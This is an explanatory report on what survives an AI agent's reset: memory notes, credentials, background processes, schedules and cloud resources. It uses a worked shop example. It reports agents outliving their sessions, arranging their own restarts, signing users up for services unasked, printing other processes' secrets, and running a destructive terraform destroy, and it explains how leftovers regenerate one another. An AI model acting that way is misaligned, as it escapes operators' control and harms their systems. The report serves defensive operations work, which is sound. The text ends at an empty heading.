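A complete wipe can make an agent much less useful. In the Memorix experiments, coding agents solved 64.6% of tasks with a prepared selection of project memory and 44.4% without memory. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) reports that a coding agent called Trae solved no tasks when all its earlier tool output and reasoning were deleted. In every run, it repeated one directory listing until it reached the limit. Trae lost its place in the middle of a task, so the result overstates the harm of a reset between tasks. But an agent that starts from nothing may still lose a procedure that took days to work out, repeat a mistake it had already recorded, or ignore preferences that users have explained before.

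Old memory can also be worse than no memory. Zhang and colleagues gave agents documentation for Torch, a programming library. The agents passed 75.6% of tasks with documentation for the right version, 71.1% with no documentation, and 37.8% with documentation for the wrong version. The shop's note could cause a similar problem, because the number of servers needed during a sale is wasteful in a quiet month.

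The operator can clear every place in the table of carriers and still pass on a few reviewed notes, each with its source. For the response-time note, the operator could pass on the two measurements, the fact that they come from a sale, the name of the instance that took them, and the name of the file with the raw data, but leave out the advice to keep four servers. The new instance would then have the evidence without the old instance's conclusion. Preferences are simpler, since users or the operator can restate them in a new file.

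A defence that Zha and Wang developed against hostile instructions suggests that agents can still work normally under such controls. The harness tracks text from untrusted sources, locks the main instruction files, accepts only entries in a fixed format into trusted memory, and restricts what an agent may do after reading outside text. They tested the defence on only one of their three agent frameworks, where it blocked every attack they had demonstrated while still letting agents read files, update memory and send authorised messages. They have not published how much it slows an agent down. Because the defence targets hostile text, it would not catch a note that was written in good faith but is out of date.

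### What a review can miss

Experiments confirm the risk of approving notes one at a time. In the MemCut conversations, Zhang and colleagues found that no single supporting message revealed a secret, but together the messages revealed it in 96% to 99% of cases. For example, the shop's operator might delete the advice to rent more servers but approve three harmless notes: traffic peaks on Fridays, the Friday peak is 900 visitors a minute, and two servers can handle 500. The new instance could easily conclude from these notes that the shop should rent more servers.

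Notes can also affect an agent's choices without containing the words a reviewer would search for. In *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an agent chose between two nearly equivalent providers after a user had withdrawn an earlier objection to one of them. An agent that had never seen the objection avoided that provider 32% of the time. When the researchers removed the original statement but kept the agent's own summaries and plans, the rate was 80%, and the agent never mentioned the reason. When they removed a list of forbidden phrases from the whole transcript, the rate stayed at 100% and fell only after they added the provider's brand name to the list. A keyword search therefore works best when the reviewer already knows what to look for. These tests ran within a continuing session, so the effect may be smaller after a reset. However, an approved summary could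 carry the same preference into a new run.

The record of a note's source can be incomplete too. Ameur and colleagues tried a version of Linera that recorded only the three most similar sources for each memory, and the topics of 13 of the 71 deleted secrets remained readable. Recording everything in the model's context prevented this but caused the larger losses described above. A reviewer who approves an instruction file also has to open every file it imports and save the exact text of each, because a later edit to an imported file would change what the new instance reads without changing the approved file.

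## Credentials that still work after the agent stops

Even if an operator removes every note the old instance wrote, the new instance may still inherit the old one's access, which fails the second standard. A service checks the credential sent with a request and often cannot tell which program sent the request. The shop agent's extra API key therefore works for the instance that created it, for the watcher program that instance left running, and for a new instance that finds the key in a configuration file.

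A key that still works after the agent stops would also work for a stranger who obtained it. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used AI agents to search GitHub, where developers store code, for the secrets that applications use to identify themselves. The agents then acted inside the affected organisations as if they were those applications. Ding and colleagues warn in their survey that a cached credential can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse.

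### How each kind of credential ends

Several of the credentials below are part of OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password. The program sends an access token with each request. When that token expires, the program uses a refresh token to get a new one.

| Credential | How a service recognises it | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| API key | The issuer finds it in its records | When someone disables or deletes it at the issuer; many keys have no expiry date |
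| OAuth access token | The service asks the issuer about it, or checks it alone if it is self-contained | At expiry, often after about an hour; sometimes earlier |
| OAuth refresh token | The issuer accepts it in exchange for new access tokens | At expiry, or when the issuer revokes it |
| Self-contained signed token | The service checks the issuer's digital signature without contacting the issuer | At the expiry time written in the token, unless the service also checks a list of revoked tokens |
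| Browser session | The website matches a cookie with its record of the login | At a time limit, or when the website ends the session |
| SSH key, used to log in to servers | The server has the matching public key on a list | When someone removes the public key from every server that lists it |
| Temporary cloud role session | The cloud provider checks the session and the role's current permissions | At expiry, or when a new policy blocks it |

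Deleting the agent's copy ends none of them, not even the temporary credentials that AWS's command-line tool caches on disk.

Four events can end access, and people often confuse them. A credential expires automatically at a time the issuer sets in advance. Revocation stops a credential before that time, and it is usually the only way to stop one with no expiry date. Rotation replaces a credential with a new one, but the old one keeps working until it expires or someone revokes it. Deleting the identity, meaning the account or role behind the credentials, normally ends all of them together. It can miss a self-contained token that services accept without contacting the issuer, and it does not affect credentials the agent created under a different account.

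### Revocation under OAuth and on AWS

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013; RFC 7009) sets out the standard procedure for revoking OAuth tokens. A program that no longer needs a token sends it to the issuing server, which invalidates it. The standard requires servers to support revocation for refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens.

Whether a revoked access token stops working immediately depends on how services check it. If the token is only a reference to a record held by the issuer, the service has to check with the issuer on every use, so it detects the revocation immediately. A service can check a self-contained token without contacting the issuer, so stopping one before it expires requires extra communication between the two, which the standard does not define. Issuers can instead give access tokens short lifetimes to limit how long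 a revoked one keeps working.

When a program revokes a refresh token, the server should also invalidate all access tokens from the same grant (the user's original permission), if it can revoke access tokens. If the operator revokes only an access token, the server doesn't have to revoke the refresh token, and anyone who holds a refresh token that is still valid can immediately obtain a new access token.

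A revocation request has to contain the token and come from the program that received it. An operator who has already wiped the agent's disk may no longer have the token, and would then have to end the grant through the service's account settings. The server also reports success if the token was already invalid, so a mistyped token gets the same response as a real revocation.

According to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, the credentials for a role session stay valid until they expire, but AWS checks their permissions at every request. An operator can make a session useless by removing its permissions. However, a storage bucket can have its own access rules, and an agent allowed by those rules may still get in unless the operator adds an explicit deny.

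The AWS console also has a button that revokes a role's active sessions. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the button attaches a policy to the role that denies all requests from sessions started before a cut-off, about 30 seconds after the click. The policy affects everyone using the role, and AWS warns that users can lose unsaved work. It doesn't affect long-term keys or sessions started after the cut-off, so a leftover program that can still assume the role can regain access by starting a new session.

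### A timeline from 10:00 to a month later

The following example rests on these assumptions:

- The agent stops at 10:00. It holds a one-hour access token, a 90-day refresh token and a 12-hour role session, all issued at that moment, and an API key with no expiry date.
- The access token is self-contained, and services accept it until it expires.
- The refresh token works for the full 90 days, and each use produces another one-hour access token.
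- The API key belongs to a separate service, and nothing the agent left behind can start another role session.
- In the second case, the operator revokes the refresh token at 10:01 and does nothing else.

| Time | What works if nobody revokes anything | What works if the operator revokes only the refresh token |
|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | Access token, refresh token, role session, API key | Access token, role session, API key |
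| 12:00 | Refresh token and any new access token, role session, API key | Role session, API key |
| 12:00 the next day | Refresh token and any new access token, API key | API key |
| A month later | Refresh token and any new access token, API key | API key |

Without revocation, the original access token expires at 11:00, but a leftover program can use the refresh token to replace it. The program could obtain its last access token just before the 90 days end and use it for almost another hour. Revoking the refresh token cuts this access from 90 days to at most an hour. If the services checked every access token with the issuer and the issuer revoked the whole grant, access would end at about 10:01.

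The role session ends at 22:00 in both cases. Twelve hours is the maximum AWS allows for a role session, and the default is one hour, so many sessions would end sooner. If the operator starts the new instance the next day, the role session will already have expired, but the API key will still work because it has no expiry date.

### Credentials made with other credentials

It is optimistic to assume that nothing can start another role session, because an agent with a cloud login can often create API keys. With a key that has enough permissions, it can also create user accounts, which can have their own keys. Revoking the first credential does not necessarily revoke the ones made with it.

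To find them all, the operator starts with the credentials issued to the agent and adds every credential, grant or account that each one created. The operator then does the same for the additions, and repeats this until a pass finds nothing new. If C₀ is the starting set, each pass gives

Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ ∪ created(Cₙ)

and the search ends when Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ. Only then does the operator know what to revoke, as far as the records are complete.

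Suppose the shop's operator had given the agent a login for the hosting account, and the agent also had an OAuth grant for the ticket system. With some further invented details, the search could go like this:

| Pass | Credentials the operator checks | What the logs show they created |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hosting login; ticket-system grant | The extra API key |
| 2 | The extra API key | A user account called "monitor" |
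| 3 | The "monitor" account | An SSH key on both extra servers |
| 4 | The SSH key | Nothing |

An operator who disabled only the hosting login would leave the API key, the account and the SSH key in place. Revoking the API key as well would still leave a way into both servers.

The search depends on good logs, and their entries can be hard to connect. The security company Netskope points out that AWS provides no way to list temporary tokens or delete them directly. The log entry for an action does not show who created the temporary token behind it, which is recorded in a separate entry. Operators can prepare for this by giving each agent instance its own source identity, a label that cannot change once set for a session and carries over when that session assumes another role. The operator can later use the label to refuse requests from the whole chain of sessions, provided the refusal covers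 every role in it. If the logs cover only the last week of a ten-day run, the operator also needs to check the issuers' current lists of keys and accounts.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

An agent can also find credentials that it did not create. An August 2025 breach involving Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft, shows how serious the consequences can be. According to a Salesloft statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, attackers had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, and they added a guest user and set up workflows there. From there they reached Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems.

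Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025) reports that the attackers used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, a service for managing customer records. They then searched the data for more credentials, including AWS keys and passwords. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025).

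On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. This closed the route into Salesforce but did not revoke the credentials in the stolen data. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, searched its stolen support tickets and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers may have pasted in while asking for help. It replaced all of them, although it had seen no suspicious use. Cloudflare also disabled Drift's user account, revoked its client ID and secrets, and removed all Salesloft software, partly so that nobody could get back in through an old session. It then reconnected its other services one at a time with new secrets.

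These steps are close to what a reset of the credential layer requires. The shop's agent could read customers' tickets for ten days, so its operator should search for any credentials it could have read there, as well as those it created.

The breach shows that a token works for whoever has it, and that one credential can lead to many others. It is weaker evidence that organisations forget about old access. Okta, which sells identity management, presents the stolen tokens as forgotten credentials that had outlived their purpose. Larsen and colleagues do not describe them this way, and Cloudflare had connected Drift so that visitors to its website could contact the company. Many of the tokens may have belonged to connections that customers still wanted.

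### How often old access survives

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) provides better evidence of neglect. The company searches public code for credentials and later tests whether they still work. Of those it had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026. Of those found in 2025, 77% still worked. If the groups are comparable, most owners who don't replace a leaked credential within about a year leave it in place for much longer.

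GitGuardian sells tools for finding and managing such credentials, so it benefits from alarming figures. It also sampled leaked credentials, not those of stopped agents, and a key that still works may not give access to anything important. Still, owners have an unusually strong reason to revoke a key exposed in public code. Operators have less reason to revoke a leftover key that hasn't leaked, so they may be no more reliable about doing it.

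Revoking a secret at its issuer makes every copy useless, whereas hunting down the copies is impractical. On 6,943 machines infected in one software supply-chain attack, GitGuardian counted 294,842 occurrences of 33,185 different secrets, an average of about nine copies each.

*Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a report on dormant agents by the security company Arrakis, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days but kept their credentials and connections. Of all the agents examined, 19% used keys or tokens that never expired and were written into their configuration. Outsiders could still start about a quarter of the dormant agents by sending a request to a web address that did not verify the sender.

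The 76% figure probably overstates the share of agents that their owners had abandoned, since some agents run only once a month or once a quarter. The 44% that had not run for 180 days are a better guide. Arrakis, like GitGuardian, has a commercial interest in the problem, and its customers are not a random sample of companies. But these agents are similar to the shop example, in that they still have access after their work has stopped.

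### An identity of its own or a borrowed login

How easily an operator can revoke an agent's access depends on whose identity the agent used. Many agents borrow a person's login, such as a developer's GitHub token. This takes no setup, but the logs attribute the agent's actions to the developer, and revoking the token locks out the developer too. To cut off a person's active role session on AWS, an operator must apply a policy that denies that person's requests. AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* adds that a broader block may also require removing all of the user's access, ending their AWS portal session, and disabling sign-in. Few operators would cut off a colleague's access just to give an agent a new task.

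Okta recommends that each agent have an identity separate from any user's, and that its tokens stop working when the task ends. Okta sells products that do this, but whichever product the operator uses, a separate identity makes a reset easier. The operator can delete it without locking out a person, and can search the logs for everything the agent did.

For a fresh start, one identity per instance is better than one per agent. If the shop's old and new instances share an identity, a request from the leftover watcher program looks the same as one from the new instance, and the operator cannot delete the identity without cutting off both.

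A separate identity does not cover a key the agent created under the shop's main account, nor does it prevent the new instance from asking another agent for help. In the systems Arrakis examined, some agents could pass a task to a second agent that ran under its own credentials, and use the result without receiving those credentials. The shop's new instance could use the customer-service agent's access in the same way. Separate identities also leave somebody with more identities to manage, and Arrakis's chief executive says dormant agents keep their access because in most companies nobody owns them.

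### What revocation can break

Operators often leave old credentials in place because they do not know what depends on them. GitGuardian says fear of outages is the main reason so many leaked secrets still work. A single key may be in a build system, several code repositories and a container image, and outside suppliers may use it too. The security engineer who wants to revoke it often does not know which services will fail, and the developers who know are busy with other work.

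For planned changes, The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (2026), an article that promotes GitGuardian's products, recommends replacing a credential before revoking it. The team creates the new credential and stores it in a vault, a service that supplies credentials to programs. It then switches every program to the vault, watches for problems, revokes the old credential and confirms that it no longer works.

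This order suits a system in which every program should keep running, but a reset has to stop some of them. If the shop's watcher program takes its key from the vault, it will receive the replacement and keep running. Before issuing any new key, the operator therefore needs to decide which programs should have access. If a developer has copied the agent's extra key into the shop's checkout page, the operator can give the checkout its own key, give the watcher none, and then revoke the old key. If a thief may already have the old key, it is usually better to revoke it at once, even though the checkout will fail for a while.

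Revocation can also interfere with the reset, for example if the operator disables the only account that can delete the extra servers. The revocation may not last if one of those servers can get new credentials from the cloud provider on its own.

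## Running processes, scheduled jobs and cloud resources

A program that the old instance started can keep running after the reset, and if it has access to the cloud account, it can rent servers. Those servers can also start programs. If an operator removes only the programs or only the servers, whichever remains may recreate the other within minutes.

### Programs that outlive the agent

A process that starts another is the parent, and the new process is its child. The shop's agent is the parent of every shell command it runs, and those commands may have children of their own. Children keep running after their parent ends. On Linux, their new parent is init, the first process the system starts, or another process that has registered to adopt them, according to the Linux man-pages' *_exit, _Exit* (2026). An operator can then no longer find them by listing the agent's children.

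*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) tested whether three coding agents could stop their own background tasks. Claude Code's stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running under init. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool to stop them. Only Codex CLI stopped its task reliably, by sending Ctrl-C to the task's terminal. Each result was the same in all five runs. The tests covered particular versions, run without the interactive interface. Later releases may behave differently, but an operator should still check the operating system's own process list.

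The order of the clean-up matters too. Fazioli (2026), in *Lancetta how-to #6*, describes a Mac on which a coding agent's background programs ran as 28 processes and used 2.68 GB of memory. Of the 14 groups these processes formed, 12 served folders that no longer existed. Deleting a folder before the session ends also deletes the information needed to shut down its processes. The example covers only one machine and comes from a newsletter promoting a tool that finds such processes, but it gives a good reason to stop the programs before wiping the disk.

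Some agents start permanent programs without being asked. In a test from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher asked an agent named Ash to put the time of its last check into a file and watch whether the file went stale. Ash wrote two shell scripts that looped endlessly and announced that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash warned that the scripts would be hard to stop later, but left the first two running. In another test, an agent named Flux scheduled a job to check for messages from Ash indefinitely. The researchers designed these tests to produce loops, so the tests do not measure how common the behaviour is.

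Sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts, can also keep running after the main agent stops. Whether they do depends on the harness. Ke notes that many frameworks run all their agents inside one process, so ending that process ends them all. In one of Ke's tests, an agent with eight turns to search 1,000 files started ten workers, and some of those started 25 more between them, for a total of 36 sessions. Sub-agents may also have all of the main agent's abilities. In all 45 runs of the tests by Li and colleagues, a sub-agent could write outside the working folder exactly when its parent could.

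### What remains when a process ends

When an agent process in Ke's system, Quine, ends, its memory disappears but its files stay. Ke also describes a third place for state, environment variables. These are short named values, such as a setting or a key, that a program receives when it starts. Each child process gets its own copy, which remains after the parent process ends.

Developers often supply API keys through environment variables. If the shop's agent started the watcher program with a key in its environment, the watcher still has the key after the operator ends the agent and deletes the configuration file. A new instance on the same machine might find the key in the watcher's environment. In tests by Li and colleagues, a process could read the environment variables of any other process that belonged to the same user. When the researchers asked agents to read such a secret, Codex CLI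 printed it in five of five runs and Claude Code in four of five, while Gemini CLI masked it every time.

A Quine agent can also replace itself with a new copy of its own program. This clears the conversation but keeps the environment variables, the open files and, by default, the task. One agent did this about 12 times while working through 279,000 tokens of text, and kept track of its progress outside the conversation. These restarts were meant to continue the same task, so they were not complete resets.

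### Triggers that restart what the operator stopped

Killing a process achieves little if a trigger starts it again. On most Linux systems, the service manager systemd starts and supervises background programs. By default it does not restart a service that stops, but a developer or an agent can change that setting. According to the manual, as quoted by djangocas.dev, systemd can then restart a service if someone kills its process, but not if the operator stops the service through systemd itself. Stapelberg (2024) gives the default restart delay as 100 milliseconds, and systemd stops restarting the service only if it crashes more than five times in ten seconds. An operator who kills the watcher once might therefore see it back in the process list immediately and conclude that the command failed.

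Stopping a service through systemd normally ends all its processes, including child processes. According to *systemd.kill(5)*, a different setting ends only the main process, so the others can keep running while the service counts as stopped. Agents sometimes also arrange for a program to restart after someone kills it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports two runs in which an agent did this without being asked.

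Other triggers may be on machines that the operator doesn't think to check. A queue stores requests until a worker program collects them, so a request from the old run can wait for a worker that starts after the reset. A webhook is a web address that one service calls to notify another of an event. A build pipeline tests and installs new code whenever a developer changes it. If the shop's agent added the watcher to the site's build pipeline, the pipeline will reinstall it the next time a developer changes the site, even if only to correct a spelling mistake.

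Many triggers run fixed code. The shop's hourly job, for example, might measure response times and write them to a file. Other triggers call a model with a saved prompt, which creates a new agent with the old instructions. If the saved prompt is "keep the site fast", that agent can try methods the first instance never tried. Resetting the first agent doesn't stop the schedule from creating more agents with the old task.

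Clearing an earlier Claude Code session has no effect on a cloud scheduled task. Anthropic describes such a task as a saved prompt with a choice of code repositories and connectors, which are links to outside services. The task includes all of the user's connectors unless the user removes some. It can start at a set time, on a request to a web address or after an event on GitHub. Each run is normally a new session, which treats the saved prompt as its assignment and not as untrusted text, although the prompt cannot approve actions during the run. The task belongs to one person's account and is not shared with teammates, so a colleague who carries out the reset may not know it exists.

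Removing the scheduled task's access may only pause it. If the GitHub connection is missing when a run is due, the task skips that run, but it resumes if the user reconnects within 72 hours. The shop's operator needs to delete the task itself, because if they disconnected GitHub for the clean-up and reconnected it the next day for the new instance, the old task would start working again.

Schedules inside a session are easier to deal with because they last at most seven days, but closing the terminal does not always stop them. According to Anthropic, if the user moves the session to the background, its repeating prompts continue without an open terminal.

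Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* compares two kinds of schedule in the Hermes agent, only one of which depends on the old conversation. A heartbeat adds a prompt to the existing conversation whenever the session is idle, whereas a scheduled job starts an isolated session each time and survives a restart of the program. That session has an empty context window, but its instructions may come from the old run. OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks* describes a scheduler that runs outside the model and keeps its jobs in a file on disk, so restarting the agent does not remove them and they have to be deleted separately.

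### What cloud resources can keep doing

A cloud account can contain many kinds of resource, and deleting one often leaves related items behind.

| Resource | What it can keep doing | What may remain after its deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Run programs and obtain credentials | Disks, snapshots and the DNS record that points to it |
| Function | Run code whenever its trigger fires | Its role, its logs and the trigger |
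| Storage | Supply files to other programs | Copies elsewhere |
| Database | Supply old data to applications | Snapshots and backups |
| Network rule | Let outside traffic reach a machine | Other rules that allow the same traffic |
| DNS record, which links a name to an address | Send visitors to the old address | Cached copies, for a limited time |
| Role | Give programs its permissions | Access rules elsewhere that mention it |
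| Account | Contain all of the above | Resources and permissions in other accounts |

A server with an attached role is a particular problem because it needs no stored key. On AWS, a program on such a server requests temporary credentials from a local address, and AWS supplies new ones before the old ones expire. The server would still have access even if the operator deleted every key the agent created. Revoking the role's current sessions would not block credentials issued later. To end the server's access, the operator has to remove the role's permissions or delete the server.

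Deleting the server may not be enough if a scaling rule sets how many copies of it the cloud provider should keep running. If the minimum is two and the operator deletes one, the provider starts a replacement from a saved template. The operator first has to set the number of copies to zero or delete the rule.

### Why deletion tools miss resources

Many teams manage cloud resources with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes them based on configuration files. It records the resources it manages in a state file, and its `destroy` command deletes only what that file lists, so it misses servers created by hand or by a cloud function. tianpan.co's *Credentials Residue* points out that agents typically create resources outside Terraform as they work, so removing the agent's code leaves these resources in place.

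The state file can also lack resources that Terraform created. In an example from freeCodeCamp, two engineers apply changes at the same time. The cloud account ends up with both changes but the state file records only one, so Terraform later proposes to create the unrecorded resource again. Locking the state file while one engineer applies changes prevents this.

A state file that lists too much can also lead an agent to delete resources that are still in use. Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes using Claude Code in February 2026 to move a website to AWS. The Terraform state file was on an old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began to create duplicates of them. Grigorev stopped it, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and then copied over an archive containing the older state file. The agent unpacked the archive and ran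 `terraform destroy`. That state file also listed the live resources of another project, a course platform with two and a half years of student work, and the command deleted them all.

Both mistakes came from a state file that did not match what the agent had created. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, while Grigorev also blames relying too much on the agent. The backups visible in the AWS console disappeared along with the database. AWS support then found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. A cloud provider may therefore still have data after the customer's console shows none.

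Tags, the labels that users attach to cloud resources, offer another way to find what an agent created. *Credentials Residue* recommends tagging every resource with the agent's ID at creation, so that a search can later find them all. The usual failure, according to the article, is that a team tags the resources of new agents but never those of a dozen older ones. Agents can also create things their users did not request and would not think to look for. Smith (2026), in *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services*, reports that Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on a computer. The agent fixed it but also signed Posta up for AWS services, and he was not sure what else it had touched.

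Careful operators also leave some data and resources in place on purpose. HashiCorp's *Decommission infrastructure resources* recommends backing up server images and databases before deleting them. A server image copies the whole disk, so it may include the watcher program and the old agent's notes. HashiCorp also describes a setting in Terraform, its infrastructure tool, that protects a resource from deletion by making `terraform destroy` stop with an error until someone removes the setting.

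### AWS's procedure for a lost state file

AWS's Account Factory for Terraform (AFT) sets up new AWS accounts automatically, and AWS has published instructions for deleting AFT's resources without the state file. In *Clean up AWS Account Factory for Terraform (AFT) resources safely*, Malviya lists counts totaling 170 resources across 14 services, including 62 stored parameters, 40 roles and 17 Lambda functions.

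The operator first searches for the tag that AFT puts on its resources. The search does not cover every resource type, so the operator then checks one console after another for the names of the rest, which include logs, a backup vault and the alias of an encryption key in a second region. The operator then signs in to three further accounts to delete storage, more roles and an event rule. The event rule is a trigger in a different account from most of what AFT created.

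The order of deletion also matters, because some roles depend on others and the operator may be unable to detach a network gateway until certain connections are gone. In three of the four accounts, the operator also has to confirm that no active service uses the roles. Malviya warns that the work can take several hours and that nobody can recover the deleted resources.

This was a relatively easy case because AWS designed the product, tested the procedure on a particular version and knew the names of the resources, many of which begin with "aft". Other versions may still have resources that the instructions do not cover. An operator cleaning up after an agent that improvised for ten days has no list of resource names, although the agent probably created far fewer than 170 resources.

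### Finding what must go first in the shop

Terraform can graph the dependencies between resources, which helps an operator choose a workable deletion order. To prevent leftovers from returning, the operator also needs to know which ones can recreate others. With a few more invented details, the shop's leftovers behave as follows.

| Leftover | What it recreates | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly job | The watcher program | Within an hour |
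| Watcher program | The cloud function | Within a minute |
| Cloud function | The watcher program and either extra server | Within five minutes |
| Two extra servers | Nothing | |
| Snapshot of a server's disk | Nothing | |
| DNS record for the servers | Nothing | |

The function can restart the watcher because the cloud provider has a service that runs commands remotely on the agent's machine. With an arrow for "recreates", the graph is:

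hourly job → watcher ⇄ function → servers

The obvious removals all fail:

| What the operator removes | What happens next |
|---|---|
| One server | The function replaces it |
| The watcher | The function or the hourly job starts it again |
| The function | The watcher installs it again |
| The hourly job and the watcher | The function restarts the watcher |
| The hourly job and the function | The watcher reinstalls the function |
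| The watcher and the function | The hourly job restarts the watcher, which reinstalls the function |
| The hourly job, the watcher and the function | Nothing returns |

The smallest set of leftovers the operator has to remove to stop regeneration is every one with an outgoing arrow, because any that remains can restore something the operator has already removed or is about to remove. The shop has three of these, and none is a server, even though the servers are what the shop pays for. Once the three are gone, the operator can delete the servers, the snapshot and the DNS record without any of them coming back.

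The operator can delete the hourly job first because nothing recreates it. The watcher and the function recreate each other, so pausing the function before removing either is safer. A paused function cannot restart the watcher, and the watcher does not reinstall it because it still exists. The operator can then stop the watcher and delete the function. Without the pause, the operator would have to stop the watcher less than a minute after deleting the function.

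HashiCorp recommends moving traffic away from a resource, watching for problems and only then deleting it. This suits the two extra servers, which may be handling customers' requests. It would work badly for the watcher and the function, because whichever was deleted second could restore the first during the pause.

Revoking a credential can stop one component from recreating another. If the watcher uses the agent's extra API key to install the function, revoking that key prevents the watcher from recreating anything, and the smallest set shrinks to the hourly job and the function.

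The method depends on the operator knowing what can restart or reinstall each component. If the build pipeline also installs the watcher, removing the three leftovers works only until the next code change. Slow triggers are also easy to overlook, because a watcher that hasn't reappeared after ten minutes may still return when the hourly job next runs.

### Using an environment that the operator can delete whole

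The operator can avoid much of this search by running the agent in a disposable environment from the start. Li and colleagues ran each test in a new container with no route to the internet. Deleting a container ends every process inside it, including any that outlived their parent processes, and removes the container's own disk, but not disks shared from outside. This works well for an agent that edits code and runs tests. The shop's agent also needs the internet and the cloud account, and whatever it creates there remains after the container is deleted.

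For such an agent, the operator can create a separate cloud account for each run and close it afterwards. The operator then doesn't need a complete state file or perfect tags, because everything in the account belongs to the run. A separate account would probably have protected Grigorev's course platform too, if the agent had no access to the platform's account. Grigorev put the new website in the course platform's existing network to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent had advised keeping them apart. Grigorev is now considering separate accounts for development and live services.

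The running cost can therefore be small, but somebody has to set up each account and move any wanted results out before closing it. The account also has to be separate from the others. The shop's extra servers handle requests for the live site, so they need a connection to the shop's main account, and the agent could leave a function or a network rule there. A single system can also spread across several accounts, as AFT does with resources in four. Closing the account would also leave behind a Claude Code schedule in a developer's personal account or a DNS record that another company manages.

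As a third option, the operator can give each resource an expiry date, so that a forgotten one eventually disappears without a search. Anthropic says the seven-day limit on session schedules is meant to bound how long a forgotten loop can run. A limit can also interrupt useful work. Under the seven-day limit, the shop's ten-day task would lose its hourly job before the sale was over. Anthropic suggests that users who need more time cancel the schedule and create it again before it expires. An agent that can do the same can keep a schedule going indefinitely, so the operator should control renewals. Until a leftover resource expires, it can still affect the new instance.

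| Approach | Main cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-up afterwards | Hours of searching at every reset | Resources with no record or tag; unknown triggers |
| Container for each run | Setup; wanted files need copying out | Everything the agent created outside the container |
| Cloud account for each run | Setup; a separate network; moving wanted results | Resources in other accounts; copies the provider keeps |
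| Time limits | Interrupted work; someone has to approve renewals | Leftovers that are still within their limit |

The shop would probably do best to give the agent its own cloud account for the sale, make the agent's schedules expire unless the operator renews them, and have the operator keep a list of every connection from that account to the main one. Some clean-up by hand would remain, but it would start from this short list instead of a search through everything the shop owns.

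## How leftover infrastructure carries earlier aims forward

The shop's leftovers can restore one another, and what they restore serves the sale, even though the new instance's job is to cut hosting costs. The weaker claim about such a situation is that leftovers keep serving the earlier run's aim, whatever the new instance is trying to do. This could be true even on a machine with no language model. The stronger claim is that the new instance comes to pursue the earlier aim itself. Whether that happens depends on how models respond to what they find.

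### Leftovers that keep working for the old aim

The weaker claim follows from three premises:

1. An agent with a long task builds things that serve its aim.
2. Some of these things work without the agent's context.
3. Clearing the context leaves them working.

So after the reset, something continues to serve the old aim until someone removes it or it expires. The first premise is hard to dispute, since an agent that has to keep a site fast for ten days has good reason to automate the work. The second is true only of leftovers that can run without the conversation, such as the shop's cloud function, which reads traffic figures. A plan that exists only in the conversation is lost in the reset. Neither premise depends on what the new instance knows or intends, so the conclusion holds even if that instance follows its instructions perfectly.

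In the shop, the new instance sees two servers that the quieter site hardly needs and deletes them. The function still applies the threshold from the sale and replaces them within five minutes. Suppose the new instance deletes both again at the start of every hour, and the hosting company charges by the minute. The shop then pays for the servers for at least 55 minutes of each hour and saves about 8% of their cost at most. If a replacement takes up to r minutes and the new instance deletes the servers every T minutes, the largest share it can save is

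r / T

To save even half the cost, it would have to delete the servers every ten minutes, and customers might notice the site slowing down each time. Both programs are working as intended, but they serve different aims, and the operator has withdrawn only one of those aims.

### Three ways the new instance could adopt the old aim

The new instance will probably try to explain why the servers keep coming back. It might suspect an old program or conclude that the shop needs them.

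Leftover infrastructure can push the new instance towards the second explanation by sending it text. Each time a server disappears and pages slow down, the watcher program could send an alert: "Response time above one second. Add a server." The new instance may read this as a sign of a current problem, although the first instance chose both the threshold and the advice. An operator who reviewed every saved note before the reset would not have seen the alert, because the watcher writes it only after the new instance acts.

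An agent can also infer a task from a half-finished system. If a configuration file specifies four servers and only two are running, the agent may decide that its job is to supply the other two. *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) describes a benchmark run that was supposed to have no skills, but the agent found old skill files on the disk and executed them. Using a procedure is a smaller step than adopting its purpose, but Ding and colleagues warn that an agent can replay a skill from one successful run in a situation it no longer fits.

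The third way is through other people. During the sale, a developer may have connected a dashboard to the watcher, and customers may have become used to fast pages. When the new instance removes something they rely on, they complain, and maintaining it starts to look like part of the job. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, makes a similar point about files, tickets and shared records: other actors can rely on an agent's output after the run has ended, and editing the agent's memory does not change that. This is the most speculative of the three ways, and it is hard to distinguish from good judgement because the people who complain may be right.

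### Experiments with inherited transcripts

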